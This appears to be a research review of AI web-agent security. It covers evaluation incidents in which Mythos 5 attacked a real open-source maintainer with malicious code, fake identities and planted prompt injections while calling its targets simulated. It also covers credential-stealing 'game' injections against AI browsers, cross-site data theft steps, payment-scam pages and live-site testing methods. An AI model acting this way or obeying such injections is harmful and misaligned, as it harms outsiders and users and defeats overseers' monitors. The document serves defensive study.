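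UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It also planted prompt injections meant for other people's AI coding assistants. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

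These agents' task was to attack something, and they went beyond the intended targets. No hostile page had hijacked them, so nine in 43 is not an attack success rate. The incident matters for web agents because Mythos 5 mistook the live internet for part of a test, describing its real targets as simulated, and was able to act on that mistake.

Nine in 43 is also only a rough guide to how often Mythos 5 would behave this way. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, although it also broke the rules in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. The runs weren't independent either. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, which testers can't reset between runs as they can a container, and later agents found and used them.

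### The same run with more evidence

Mythos 5 may have attacked the maintainer because it thought the maintainer wasn't real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by editing one of the model's summaries of its own work. On long tasks, the software periodically has the model write such a summary and continue from it. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" and "sim" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the evaluation and that Mythos 5 was on the real internet.

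In some runs, they let the model continue from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access made up the responses to the model's actions, so nothing reached a real person. In other runs, they asked the model about the maintainer instead. For each model, they ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no added statements to all 16.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 additions, it still continued attacking in all 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues count preparing an attack as attacking, so not every run included an attempt to do harm. When they also added a section explicitly telling the model not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. The model might give this instruction more weight if it came from the user or the developer, as it normally would.

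Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. Opus 5.5 never attacked. The result depends partly on which question the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between the models' answers and their actions was clear just for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

The added evidence changed Mythos 5's statements far more than its actions. In the formula for the effect of suspicion, $p_t$ and $p_r$ would be nearly equal for this model on this task, so a more convincing sandbox would barely have changed its score. This conclusion is tentative because the replication was also a simulation, and the model may have noticed.

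### Weak reasons for a convenient conclusion

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reasons that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 gave more of them than any other model. In about 90% of its answers, it cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers also have such files. It sometimes argued that the maintainer must be part of the challenge because the challenge had to be solvable. In 12% of answers, it treated the 2026 date as a sign that the environment was artificial, although the year really was 2026.

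Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model tends to conclude whatever would make it acceptable to continue the task. Part of their evidence is that every invalid reason the model gave was for believing the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real, so only the false conclusion needed bad arguments. Stronger evidence is that less capable Anthropic models gave fewer such reasons, and that Mythos 5 said the maintainer was simulated more often as it got further into the task.

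In a separate incident, during one of Anthropic's cyber evaluations, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic later showed individual tool outputs from that run to fresh copies of the model without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to interpret the outputs as signs of a real system. But they also hadn't seen the original prompt, which wrongly said that there was no internet access, so the model's focus on finishing the task may not explain the whole difference.

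In another incident that Anthropic examined, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but attacked it anyway. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because the company shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic reran parts of this incident with clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

### Why newer models did better

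Both organizations then tested newer models in simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 varied cyber challenges in which the agent started from a summary of failed attempts. They measured how often the agent tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Anthropic built a challenge whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope and measured how often the model took a severely harmful action.

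| Model | Attempted delivery to an outsider (Järviniemi and colleagues) | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | About 80% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | About 30% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | About 30% |

Anthropic suggests that changes in training explain the improvement. It couldn't find a single cause of the biased reasoning in Mythos 5, but adding more alignment exercises to the reinforcement learning stage reduced such reasoning on a separate test. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models are better aligned or better at recognizing an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents this as a disagreement between the two organizations. That seems too strong,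 because the institute's researchers say only that their data can't separate the two explanations.

Suppose Mythos 5.1 never attacked when it suspected an alignment test, but otherwise attacked as often as Mythos 5. To lower the rate from 60% to 0.3%, it would have had to suspect a test in about 99.5% of runs. The 0.3% is one run in 300, so allowing for chance, the share needed could be nearer 97%. Models often don't state their suspicions, so this is possible, but it seems more likely that training accounts for at least some of the improvement.

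Neither column predicts live behaviour well. Mythos 5.1's rate is about a hundred times higher in one simulation than in the other, although the two tests also differ in how they define harm. In Anthropic's test, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly writing that their environment was simulated, so they might have behaved better on the real internet.

### What testing on the live internet costs

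Agents have also caused trouble on real sites outside hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions by Claude on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reports that in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent false information to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but it shows that a web agent can affect outsiders just by filling in a form. Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

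Such tests can burden people who never agreed to take part. In the UK incident, a maintainer had to spot malicious code, and a member of the public opened a suspicious file, though in an isolated environment. Finding out what agents have done also takes a lot of work. Anthropic's first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts missed one incident, and its later search covered about 481 million.

Live access also revealed behaviour that closed tests had missed. Anthropic says its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Once researchers knew what to look for, they could reproduce much of the behaviour in simulation. The earlier audits therefore failed at least partly because nobody had thought of the right scenario, much as fixed attacks miss weaknesses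 that an adaptive attacker finds.

Even so, each incident pushes testers back towards closed environments. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that it resumed most testing only after tightening internet controls and adding live monitoring. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic also paused some external cyber evaluations.

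In UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), an AI system simulated the entire environment so that no outsider could be harmed. GPT-6 Astra attempted to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but Järviniemi and colleagues found that it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It was right, so nobody can be sure that it would have done the same on the real internet. The attacks still shouldn't be dismissed, because they broke the rules of the exercise.

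Cutting off an agent's internet access doesn't hide a test from it, either. UK AISI put an open-source coding agent in a sandbox with almost no outside access and asked it to learn what it could. The agent identified the institute and worked out the operator's full name.

Supposedly closed environments can also be connected to the internet by mistake. All four incidents in Anthropic's September assessment happened because a misconfiguration had left internet access on. Irregular, which builds and runs such tests for AI developers, describes the same kind of mistake in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. This mistake is especially dangerous because the prompt has told the agent that it is offline, which gives it a reason to treat anyone it meets as simulated.

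### A web page that calls itself a game

In these incidents, nobody outside the evaluations was trying to confuse the agents about what was real. In June 2026, LayerX, which sells browser security, showed that an attacker can use a web page to cause this confusion. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, reports that the attack, which LayerX named BioShocking, worked on six AI browsers and extensions, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude extension.

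In a test by LayerX, a malicious page gave six agents a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, so they had to accept that the usual rules didn't apply. The page then presented stealing the user's login credentials as the next step in the game. All six agents copied the credentials from a harmless file LayerX had prepared and sent them to the attacker, and none flagged this as a violation of its rules.

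According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, Anthropic tried a fix that failed, and Perplexity closed the report without acting. The makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma didn't reply. LayerX benefits commercially when AI browsers look unsafe, so its judgment that Anthropic's fix failed should be checked independently. OpenAI's fix suggests the company took the problem seriously.

According to LayerX, an agent stops following its safety limits once it treats its surroundings as fictional. The demonstration fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. Mascellino reports no success rate and no comparison in which agents received the same instructions without a game. The page also redirected the agent to a site where the user was logged in, and the agent may not have detected that it was now handling private data.

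### A belief that outsiders can influence

In a game, as in a safety test, the agent may conclude that its actions have no real consequences. An attacker can encourage that conclusion with a few sentences, as Habdank did when attacking the life-support agents. The chance that an agent mistakes a live visit for a test, $b$ in the earlier formula, therefore depends partly on the attacker. Without an attacker, it may be small. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that a model showed awareness of being in a simulation 0.76% of the time during internal use.

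The attack success rate on live sites is

$$b\,p_t + (1-b)\,p_r$$

where $p_t$ applies when the agent believes it is in a test and $p_r$ when it doesn't. If the belief makes the agent careless, $p_t$ is higher and the attacker will try to raise $b$. If it makes the agent careful, the attacker will try to make the page look as real as possible. An attacker with complete control over the belief could always get the higher of the two rates.

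The careless agent in the earlier example fell for 5% of attacks when it suspected a test, and its sandbox rate of 4.2% overstated its live rate of 1.2%. If a hostile page makes the agent suspect a test as often on live sites as in the sandbox, the live rate also rises to 4.2%, and the sandbox figure is accurate for that attacker.

A replay can't show whether suggesting to an agent that it's in a game or a test would work if none of its pages do so. Testers can check this in a closed environment by running each injection with and without the suggestion. The comparison could still understate the danger, because the suggestion adds less doubt when the agent already suspects that the sandbox isn't real. If the suggestion convinced the careless agent every time, its failure rate would rise from 4.2% to 5% in the sandbox but from 1.2% to 5% on live sites.

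The same belief can undermine safeguards that rely on the agent's own account of what it is doing. Anthropic found that monitors that review a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 package upload, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Its new monitors, which block actions during a run, reliably caught such behaviour. LayerX recommends that browsers ask the user before an agent reads from a logged-in account, which can work even if the agent believes it is playing a game.

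## Injected instructions found on the live web

LayerX wrote the page that tricked those six browsers. Researchers who searched the public web for other people's injections have found very few that could seriously harm an agent's user. This is the strongest evidence that sandbox tests, in which every trial contains an attack, exaggerate the danger agents face today.

### A search of 1.2 billion addresses

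*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions. The sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). Many matches came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted the matches, handling repeats of the same text as a group, and kept only those that served as instructions to an AI system.

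The archive contained 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two services that index internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Chen and colleagues say this scan and a second one by Google found tens of thousands of pages. That seems too high, since Google published no total.

Site owners wrote about 81% of the injections in the archive. Only 220, on 127 pages, came from users' comments and posts, even though benchmarks such as WASP place their attacks there. Product reviews containing injections, a natural test case, were almost absent from the public web in late 2025.

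The full collection had these apparent purposes:

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 7,311 |
| Stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 3,358 |
| Reveal whether the visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 2,356 |
| Replace the task, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 1,460 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 1,257 |
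| Obtain secrets or hidden instructions | 13 | 10 |

Some injections have more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total, and the study gives no single figure for the malicious share. The categories are also debatable. Khodayari and colleagues count disruption as offensive, but a site owner who makes a scraper print random numbers may only want to keep it away. The clearest attempts at serious harm are the 13 in the last row and 157 in the first row that contain commands such as deleting files or databases. Together they are about 1% of the collection.

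The models mostly ignored these texts. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarize the pages containing them, giving each model every page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Closed commercial models followed it in 0.6% of runs and small open models in 4.2%. The rate reached 8% when the small models received the page as plain text, which removes the clues that someone had hidden the instruction.

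Some of the low rates reflect failed runs more than resistance to injections. When models received the full server response, about a quarter of runs ended in an error, usually because the page was too long. The models also had no tools, so they could follow an injection only by writing something other than the requested summary.

Google reached similar conclusions in *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) after scanning several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages. Google searched for known phrases, had Gemini judge whether each passage looked out of place, and then had people review the results. Most of the injections were pranks, advice to AI summarizers, self-promotion or attempts to keep AI systems away. A few tried to steal data or delete the user's files, but they looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google saw little sign of the data-theft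 techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

Google's malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Without the underlying counts, this could mean a few extra pages or many. Google also sells a browser agent, so it benefits if present attacks look weak, though it predicts that they will become more common and more sophisticated. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covers Google's scan and a report by the security company Forcepoint, describes the web as slowly filling up with traps, but eight pages per million is still a small share.

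### Pages that ask agents for money

The clearest examples of criminal use are two campaigns that the security company Zscaler reported in July 2026. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the first as a fake documentation page for a Python library. The page told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and gave them steps for paying in cryptocurrency. The second imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat the fake site as the authoritative one. In both cases the attackers manipulated search results to make agents more likely to find the pages.

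Zscaler built its own agent that could make payments and tested it on these pages in a sandbox with 26 models. Four models (about 15%) paid, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the fake DeBank site legitimate, but only when they didn't have the real site for comparison. The 15% figure isn't an estimate of how many agents in use would pay, because some models have far more users than others and most agents may have no way to pay.

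There is no good evidence that any agent outside the sandbox paid. SC Media reports that the attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount that the page requested. The site also tried to cheat human programmers, so even a matching payment might have come from a person. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, nevertheless says in its AI-generated summary that the campaigns caused financial losses. Zscaler sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial reason to publicize them, but its finding about the wallet counts against the claim that they caused losses.

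### What the scans can miss

A keyword search tends to find the crudest attacks. Of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, 99% contained a command to abandon the model's current task. But many of their search phrases describe such commands, so the figure partly reflects how they searched. Developers also train models to resist these commands, which helps explain why so few of the injections worked.

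Instructions with gentler wording can have more effect. Chen and colleagues found about 70 sites whose llms.txt file, a public file meant for AI readers, told models how to describe the site, which of its pages to prefer or which products to recommend. Across six open models, adding the directive raised the share of answers that agreed with it from 50.0% to 56.9%. With a warning to treat the text as untrusted, the gain was still 6.7 points. These directives are advertisements more than attacks, but an attacker could write in the same style and avoid most keyword searches.

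Scans are also more likely to find injections that stay up for a long time. A crawler that visits an address once, at a random time in the year, has about a 1 in 180 chance of catching a two-day attack but will always catch a permanent one, so injections look more durable than they are. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection then. But of the 4,608 injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in ordinary page elements, 1,583 were gone when they checked again in January 2026.

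Other attacks never enter the archive. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, so the scans cannot detect injections in email or private messages, which an agent may read while logged in to its user's accounts. Text searches miss instructions inside images, and saving one copy of each page misses content shown only to agents. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has reported disguised injections and others that a page assembles as it loads. Unit 42's article begins with a note telling AI agents not to follow its examples, so a count of all text addressed to AI would include that safety warning.

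How much a scan finds also depends on what it counts. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on 285 of the archive's hosts, about one in 87,000. Chen and colleagues searched for a list of wordings that also covered attempts to promote a site, and found matches on 77 popular sites, more than 1% of those they visited. Some injections may not reach an agent. About half of those in the larger study were in response headers, technical information that accompanies a page but doesn't appear on it, so an agent that works from screenshots would never see them.

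Dangerous public pages would be rare even if the scan had missed most of them. The 170 injections aimed at damage or theft were on at most 151 pages. If all of those pages had come from Common Crawl, they would be one address in 8 million. If the scan had missed 99 of every 100 such pages, the true figure would be about one in 80,000.

### The rule that keeps websites apart

Researchers' attacks on publicly available browsers are much less reassuring. Many of these attacks get around the same-origin policy, a browser rule that dates from 1995. If someone has a bank's site and a malicious site open at the same time, the rule stops the malicious site from reading or changing anything on the bank's. It also applies when one site appears in a frame inside another, as many advertisements do.

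The rule restricts the code on web pages but not the user, who can copy an account number from one site and paste it into another. An agent with all of its user's access can also move data between sites, and a malicious page can contain instructions to do so.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents in January and February 2026. They made a simple test page that said Alice likes cats, and inside it they framed a page from a different domain that said she likes horses. They then asked each agent which animals Alice likes. An agent that mentioned horses had read the framed page.

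Four agents did so: ChatGPT Atlas in its Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. Brave, Edge and Firefox apparently withheld framed content from their agents. Edge's agent could read other open tabs without asking, but it couldn't type or click on a page, which limited what an attacker could do with it.

To steal data, an attacker must get the agent to send it as well as read it. In the full attack, a user asks for a summary of a page that contains a hidden instruction. The agent includes text from the other site in its summary and types the summary into a form on the attacker's page, and the page submits the form automatically. Roesner and Kohlbrenner made this work on Atlas in both directions, taking data from a frame inside the attacker's page and, as a malicious advertisement might, from the page around the attacker's frame.

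The researchers did not complete the attack on the other three browsers. Those agents had the necessary access, but the researchers found no injection that worked on them and had not tried to develop sophisticated ones. In a separate test, they made the unusually permissive request that each agent do whatever a page told it to do. Atlas complied, while Claude, Comet and Gemini refused. The study therefore shows that data theft between sites was possible in one browser, and that the model's own resistance to injections was the main remaining barrier in the other three.

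The study also doesn't measure how often any of this happens, so it can't provide an attack success rate. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recorded a behaviour as present if they saw it once, and repeated failed attempts at least three times, which is a sensible way to find out what an agent can do.

The published accounts describe no fixes in response. According to the University of Washington, where Roesner and Kohlbrenner work, OpenAI and Perplexity declined the report, Anthropic and Firefox didn't reply, and Google, Microsoft and Brave had useful discussions with the researchers. OpenAI's reason was that the report lacked a complete injection attack. Google already limited Chrome's agent to sites related to the task, though the researchers say it is unclear how Chrome decides which sites qualify, and Anthropic already blocked its agent from sensitive sites such as banks. Microsoft helped fund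 the research, and its browser was among the more restricted. But the test pages are public, so others can check the results.

Security companies have gone further against some of the same products. CyberScoop reports that Zenity used injected instructions to make Comet take over a user's password manager, and that Perplexity issued a fix in February 2026. Callahan reports that in August Zenity demonstrated attacks on Claude, Gemini, Comet, Atlas and Edge's Copilot that only required the user to visit a compromised page, and that some vendors declined to patch the vulnerabilities. Zenity has a commercial interest in such results, and a stage demonstration doesn't show how many earlier attempts failed.

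*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes an attack in which a malicious browser extension fakes a click and makes Claude for Chrome read the user's email. The victim must first install the extension. Because a web page alone can't carry out this attack, it isn't evidence about web pages.

### How attacks can be both rare and effective

The scans estimate how often an average visit meets an injection, and how well the average injection works. The browser attacks show what can happen when a capable person chooses a target. The two don't conflict, because the share of pages that are hostile, $e$, and the chance that a hostile page diverts the agent, $p$, both differ greatly between kinds of attack $j$:

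$$\text{diversions per page} = \sum_j e_j\,p_j$$

For the crude texts in Common Crawl, $e$ is about 8 in a million and $p$ is about 1.6%. Multiplying them gives roughly one diversion per 8 million pages, and most of those would end in nonsense or a wrong answer. If agents read 100 million randomly chosen public pages a day, they would follow about 13 of these instructions. The actual number would differ because agents don't choose pages at random. Injections are less common on the 10,000 most popular domains, which should lower it, but attackers who manipulate search results raise it.

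For skilled attacks, $e$ on public pages seems to be close to zero, while $p$ may be high. In the 2025 contest, participants broke even the most resistant model in about a third of the scenarios. Multiplying a contest's success rate by the scans' eight pages per million would be wrong, because those pages don't contain contest-quality attacks. Sandbox scores therefore greatly exaggerate the harm an average visit does today, even when they understate what a skilled attacker could do to a particular person.

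The low average could also change quickly. If skilled attackers added just one page per million and succeeded half the time, they would cause about four times as many diversions as all the crude injections together. A scan that counted pages with injections would show a rise of only an eighth.

### When better attacks would pay

Google expects attacks to improve because attackers weigh the effort of an attack against what they could gain. Until recently, a hijacked AI system often couldn't reliably carry out a harmful action, so attackers had little to gain. Agents with access to money and accounts make better targets, and AI tools make attacks easier to write. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers have begun to use AI models on an industrial scale, though it describes hacking in general rather than injected instructions specifically.

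The argument is easy to put in numbers. If $N$ agents visit a page, each successful attack earns $V$, and a better text raises the success rate from $p$ to $p'$ at a cost of $C$, the improvement is worth making when

$$N\,V\,(p'-p) > C$$

Suppose 1,000 agents visit a malicious page and an improvement to the attack raises its success rate from 2% to 20%. The improvement earns an extra $540 at $3 per victim, or $54,000 at $300 per victim. If it costs $5,000 to develop, it is profitable only at the higher amount. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the small sums on the fake documentation page may be deliberate, to keep payments within agents' spending limits. If so, those limits also reduce the reward for better attacks.

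Google's scan offers some support for the argument. One of its more sophisticated examples was a promotional text that an automated marketing tool had apparently written. Promotional injections can already earn money, because an assistant that recommends a business can bring it customers.

But better attacks on agents aren't inevitable. Criminals can keep cheating people, as they did with the fake documentation page, and will concentrate on agents only if that earns them more. Developers can also lower $V$ by requiring confirmation for payments, and lower $p$ by training models to resist attacks.

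Researchers could test whether attackers are getting better at writing injections by collecting new ones every few months and running them on the same set of old models. If the success rate rose, the injections must have improved, because the models would not have changed. A rise in the number of injections would not show this. Saving copies of hostile pages over time could show whether their owners revise them after failures. Researchers could also check attackers' wallets for payments that match the requested amounts, though they would still have to rule out payments from human victims.

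So far, most of these signs are missing. In the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, 54 templates account for 95% of the total, which suggests that attackers copy injections more than they steadily improve them. The fake documentation page comes closest to a purpose-built attack. It has a plausible story, a way to attract agents and a way to collect money, but nobody has shown that it earned anything from an agent.

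## Controlled attacks placed on real websites

Skilled injections are so rare on the public web that testers have to supply their own to see how an agent handles one on a real site. They can change the page after the server sends it and before the agent reads it, which leaves the site itself untouched. The agent then works on a live shop with real products and code, and no other customer sees the change.

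Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, write this as a function $I$ that alters what the agent observes. Combined with the earlier formula for a live page, the agent receives

$$P' = I\big(f(u, v, t, h)\big)$$

The site supplies $f$, so the page can still vary with the visitor, the time and past interaction. The tester supplies $I$, which contains the attack.

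### Manipulative designs on live shops

*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study dark patterns, which are page designs, such as a pre-ticked box for a protection plan, that manipulate people into choices they didn't intend. Dark patterns contain no instructions for an AI, so they aren't prompt injections, but the same method could add an injection to a page.

Guo and colleagues chose 55 sites, mostly shops, restaurants and travel companies, excluding sites whose CAPTCHAs blocked agents. For each insertion, a researcher picked a page and a dark pattern that suited it. A script reduced the page's source code to its visible parts, and a language model drafted code to add the new element in the site's style. A researcher then tested and corrected the draft, which took about 30 minutes if the draft was good. This produced 123 insertions and 313 tasks that lead the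 shopper to them.

Each test starts in a fresh browser with an extension that holds the code. Whenever a page loads, the extension goes through three steps:

- It checks whether this is the page where the insertion belongs.
- If so, it adds the element, sometimes using the name or price of the product on the page.
- Once the shopper responds, it records whether they avoided the manipulation, for instance by unticking the box.

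Guo and colleagues checked whether the insertions looked real by having 29 people each do 10 to 20 tasks in what they called a simulated online shopping experiment. When asked afterwards, 25 said they thought the pop-ups and offers came from the sites themselves. The other four suspected the researchers, one of them because the insertions looked alike across sites.

This check covered only people. An agent that starts each task without memory can't compare sites, but it might notice that the browser has no history or recognize an insertion from the published benchmark.

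The table shows how often people and five agents avoided the manipulation. Three of the agents used Browser Use with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. The other two, from OpenAI and Anthropic, saw only screenshots.

| Dark pattern | People | Browser Use agents | Screenshot-only agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine types | 67.5% | 63.8–68.3% | 62.4–63.7% |
| Pop-up advertisement | 86.2% | 93.1–100% | 65.5% |
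| Disguised advertisement | 60.0% | 45.2–69.0% | 83.9% |
| Confusing wording | 46.7% | 42.9–52.3% | 34.1–44.1% |
| Preselected option | 44.1% | 13.3–36.7% | 18.8–24.1% |
| Hidden information | 17.6% | 8.3–8.6% | 9.4–14.7% |

Guo and colleagues found no statistically significant overall difference between people and agents, but the study was too small to rule out differences on particular patterns, such as preselected options. An agent failed on hidden information if it never opened a line about extra fees, so the low scores there measure thoroughness more than resistance to manipulation.

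The way an agent reads a page had opposite effects for the two kinds of advertisement. Browser Use's list of clickable elements can include a faint close button that is easy to miss in a screenshot. But Browser Use sometimes marked a disguised button and not the small "Advertisement" label above it, so the model may have mistaken the button for part of the site.

Testing on real sites also made some runs unusable. Guo and colleagues excluded 6.4% to 12.8% of tasks, depending on the agent, because the agent never responded to the insertion, sometimes for ordinary reasons such as a coffee shop being closed at night.

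### The same kind of test on copied pages

Nobody seems to have run these tasks on copies of the same sites. In the nearest comparison, *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested dark patterns in 600 tasks on invented sites and 100 on saved copies of real pages. Agents fell for 60% to 79% of the manipulations on the invented sites and 55% to 71% on the copies, while people fell for 31% and 33% respectively. The similar rates suggest that inventing the pages didn't distort the results much, although the two sets contained different mixes of dark patterns.

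People did about as well in *SusBench*, where they fell for 32.5% of the dark patterns, but agents did much better than on the closed sites, falling for only 32% to 38%. The move to live sites might explain the agents' better results, and so might the choice of dark patterns. Cuvin and colleagues had an AI agent attempt each invented task and used the result to make the dark pattern more effective, whereas Guo and colleagues refined theirs to look realistic.

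The two studies also treat some patterns differently. In *SusBench*, agents avoided about 93% of fake claims of popularity, which could appear beside an offer they were free to decline. Cuvin and colleagues' agents fell for 60% to 94% of the patterns in the corresponding category, which can sway the choice of product. Without a matched test, we therefore can't attribute the better scores to the use of live sites.

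Inserting dark patterns makes it easier to check whether they cause an agent's failures, because the tester can turn them off. With the patterns removed, agents completed nearly all of Cuvin and colleagues' invented tasks, which shows that the patterns caused the failures. The researchers couldn't make pattern-free versions of the copied pages, because the patterns were part of the original sites.

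### Faults and pop-ups added in transit

A tester can also change pages in a proxy, a program that passes traffic between the agent and the site. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) uses one to add disruptions to existing benchmarks. The agent's computer trusts a certificate installed by the tester, so the proxy can decrypt each response, alter or delay it, and encrypt it again. The tester can set which web addresses the proxy affects and how often. Neither the agent nor the benchmark needs any changes.

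Kara and colleagues simulated failed connections and server errors on three benchmarks, using GPT-4o with a different agent framework for each. They then repeated the tests with an added instruction to reload the page after an error. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed.

| Condition | WebArena (self-hosted copies) | REAL (online replicas) | WebVoyager (live sites) |
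|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42.0% |
| Network error | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| Network error, told to reload | 7.1% | 3.6% | 41.0% |
| Server error | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30.0% |
| Server error, told to reload | 9.0% | 8.9% | 41.0% |

On the live sites, adding one instruction recovered almost all the performance lost to network errors, so most of the drop came from what the agent did after an error. The result for server errors on WebVoyager is less certain, because the gain from the instruction is 0.25 points in the paper's text but 11 points in its table.

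The copied sites exaggerated the effect of delaying a page's scripts. The delays hurt agents on the copies but not on the live sites, where success rose by two points. Kara and colleagues explain that live pages load many more scripts, so delaying five per task disrupts a smaller share of the page.

Such faults would also hinder attacks. On WebArena, network errors cut the number of steps the agent took by about three quarters, so testers should report the agent's success on ordinary tasks alongside any attack success rate.

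Kara and colleagues also used the proxy to add a hostile pop-up, but only on REAL's replicas. It offered free bitcoin, and its button led to a prank website. GPT-4o clicked it in 109 of 112 tasks, Qwen2.5-VL in 97 and the small open model GPT-OSS in 110. In all the other tasks, the agent declared at the start that the task was impossible, so it seems to have had no choice but to click or give up. Kara and colleagues say that agents usually coped with pop-ups that had a close button. These click rates are therefore poor evidence of how often agents would click such a pop-up on a real site.

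### Forged news and a fake warning

*Framework for Real-World OpenClaw Security Evaluation* (Zhao and Cui, 2026) applies the same idea to OpenClaw, a widely used agent platform. Its system, ClawTrap, sends a cloud-based agent's web traffic through a private connection to the researcher's computer. Software there can replace a whole page, place a pop-up over it, or change selected text, such as a price.

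The paper describes two demonstrations and gives no success rates. In one, the user asked what was on the BBC's website, and ClawTrap returned a forged page. GPT-5-mini summarized the invented headlines as news. GPT-5.4 reported that the page wasn't the normal BBC homepage, suggested that something might be rewriting the traffic, and proposed checking the BBC's news feed.

In the other task, ClawTrap put a fake security warning over Google's real homepage. GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and a large Qwen model identified the warning as suspicious, but GPT-5-nano mostly described the page's structure and didn't flag the warning. Zhao and Cui conclude that stronger models are better at noticing tampering. These examples fit that conclusion, but two tasks are too few to show how large or consistent the difference is.

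The attacker in this test can also rewrite a page on its way to the browser, which encryption normally prevents an outsider from doing. The test is therefore a better model of an attack through a hacked website or computer than of one by a stranger on the same wireless network.

### What the real site contributes

The experiments restore different parts of what a recording leaves out:

| Experiment | Real page complexity | Changing content | Attacker who responds | Hostile content chosen for the visitor |
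|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Yes | Yes, around a mostly fixed insertion | No | No |
| Kara and colleagues, faults on live sites | Yes | Yes, with added faults | No | No |
| Kara and colleagues, pop-up on replicas | No | Little | No | No |
| Zhao and Cui, forged page | No, the forgery replaces it | No | No | No |
| Zhao and Cui, warning on a real page | Yes | Yes, around the warning | No | No |

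Testers could run adaptive attacks on real websites. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (2025) describes a system that opens attack pages in a live browser and feeds the agent's actions back to the attacker. A proxy could give an attacker the same feedback on a real shopping site, or show an injection only to visitors that behave like agents.

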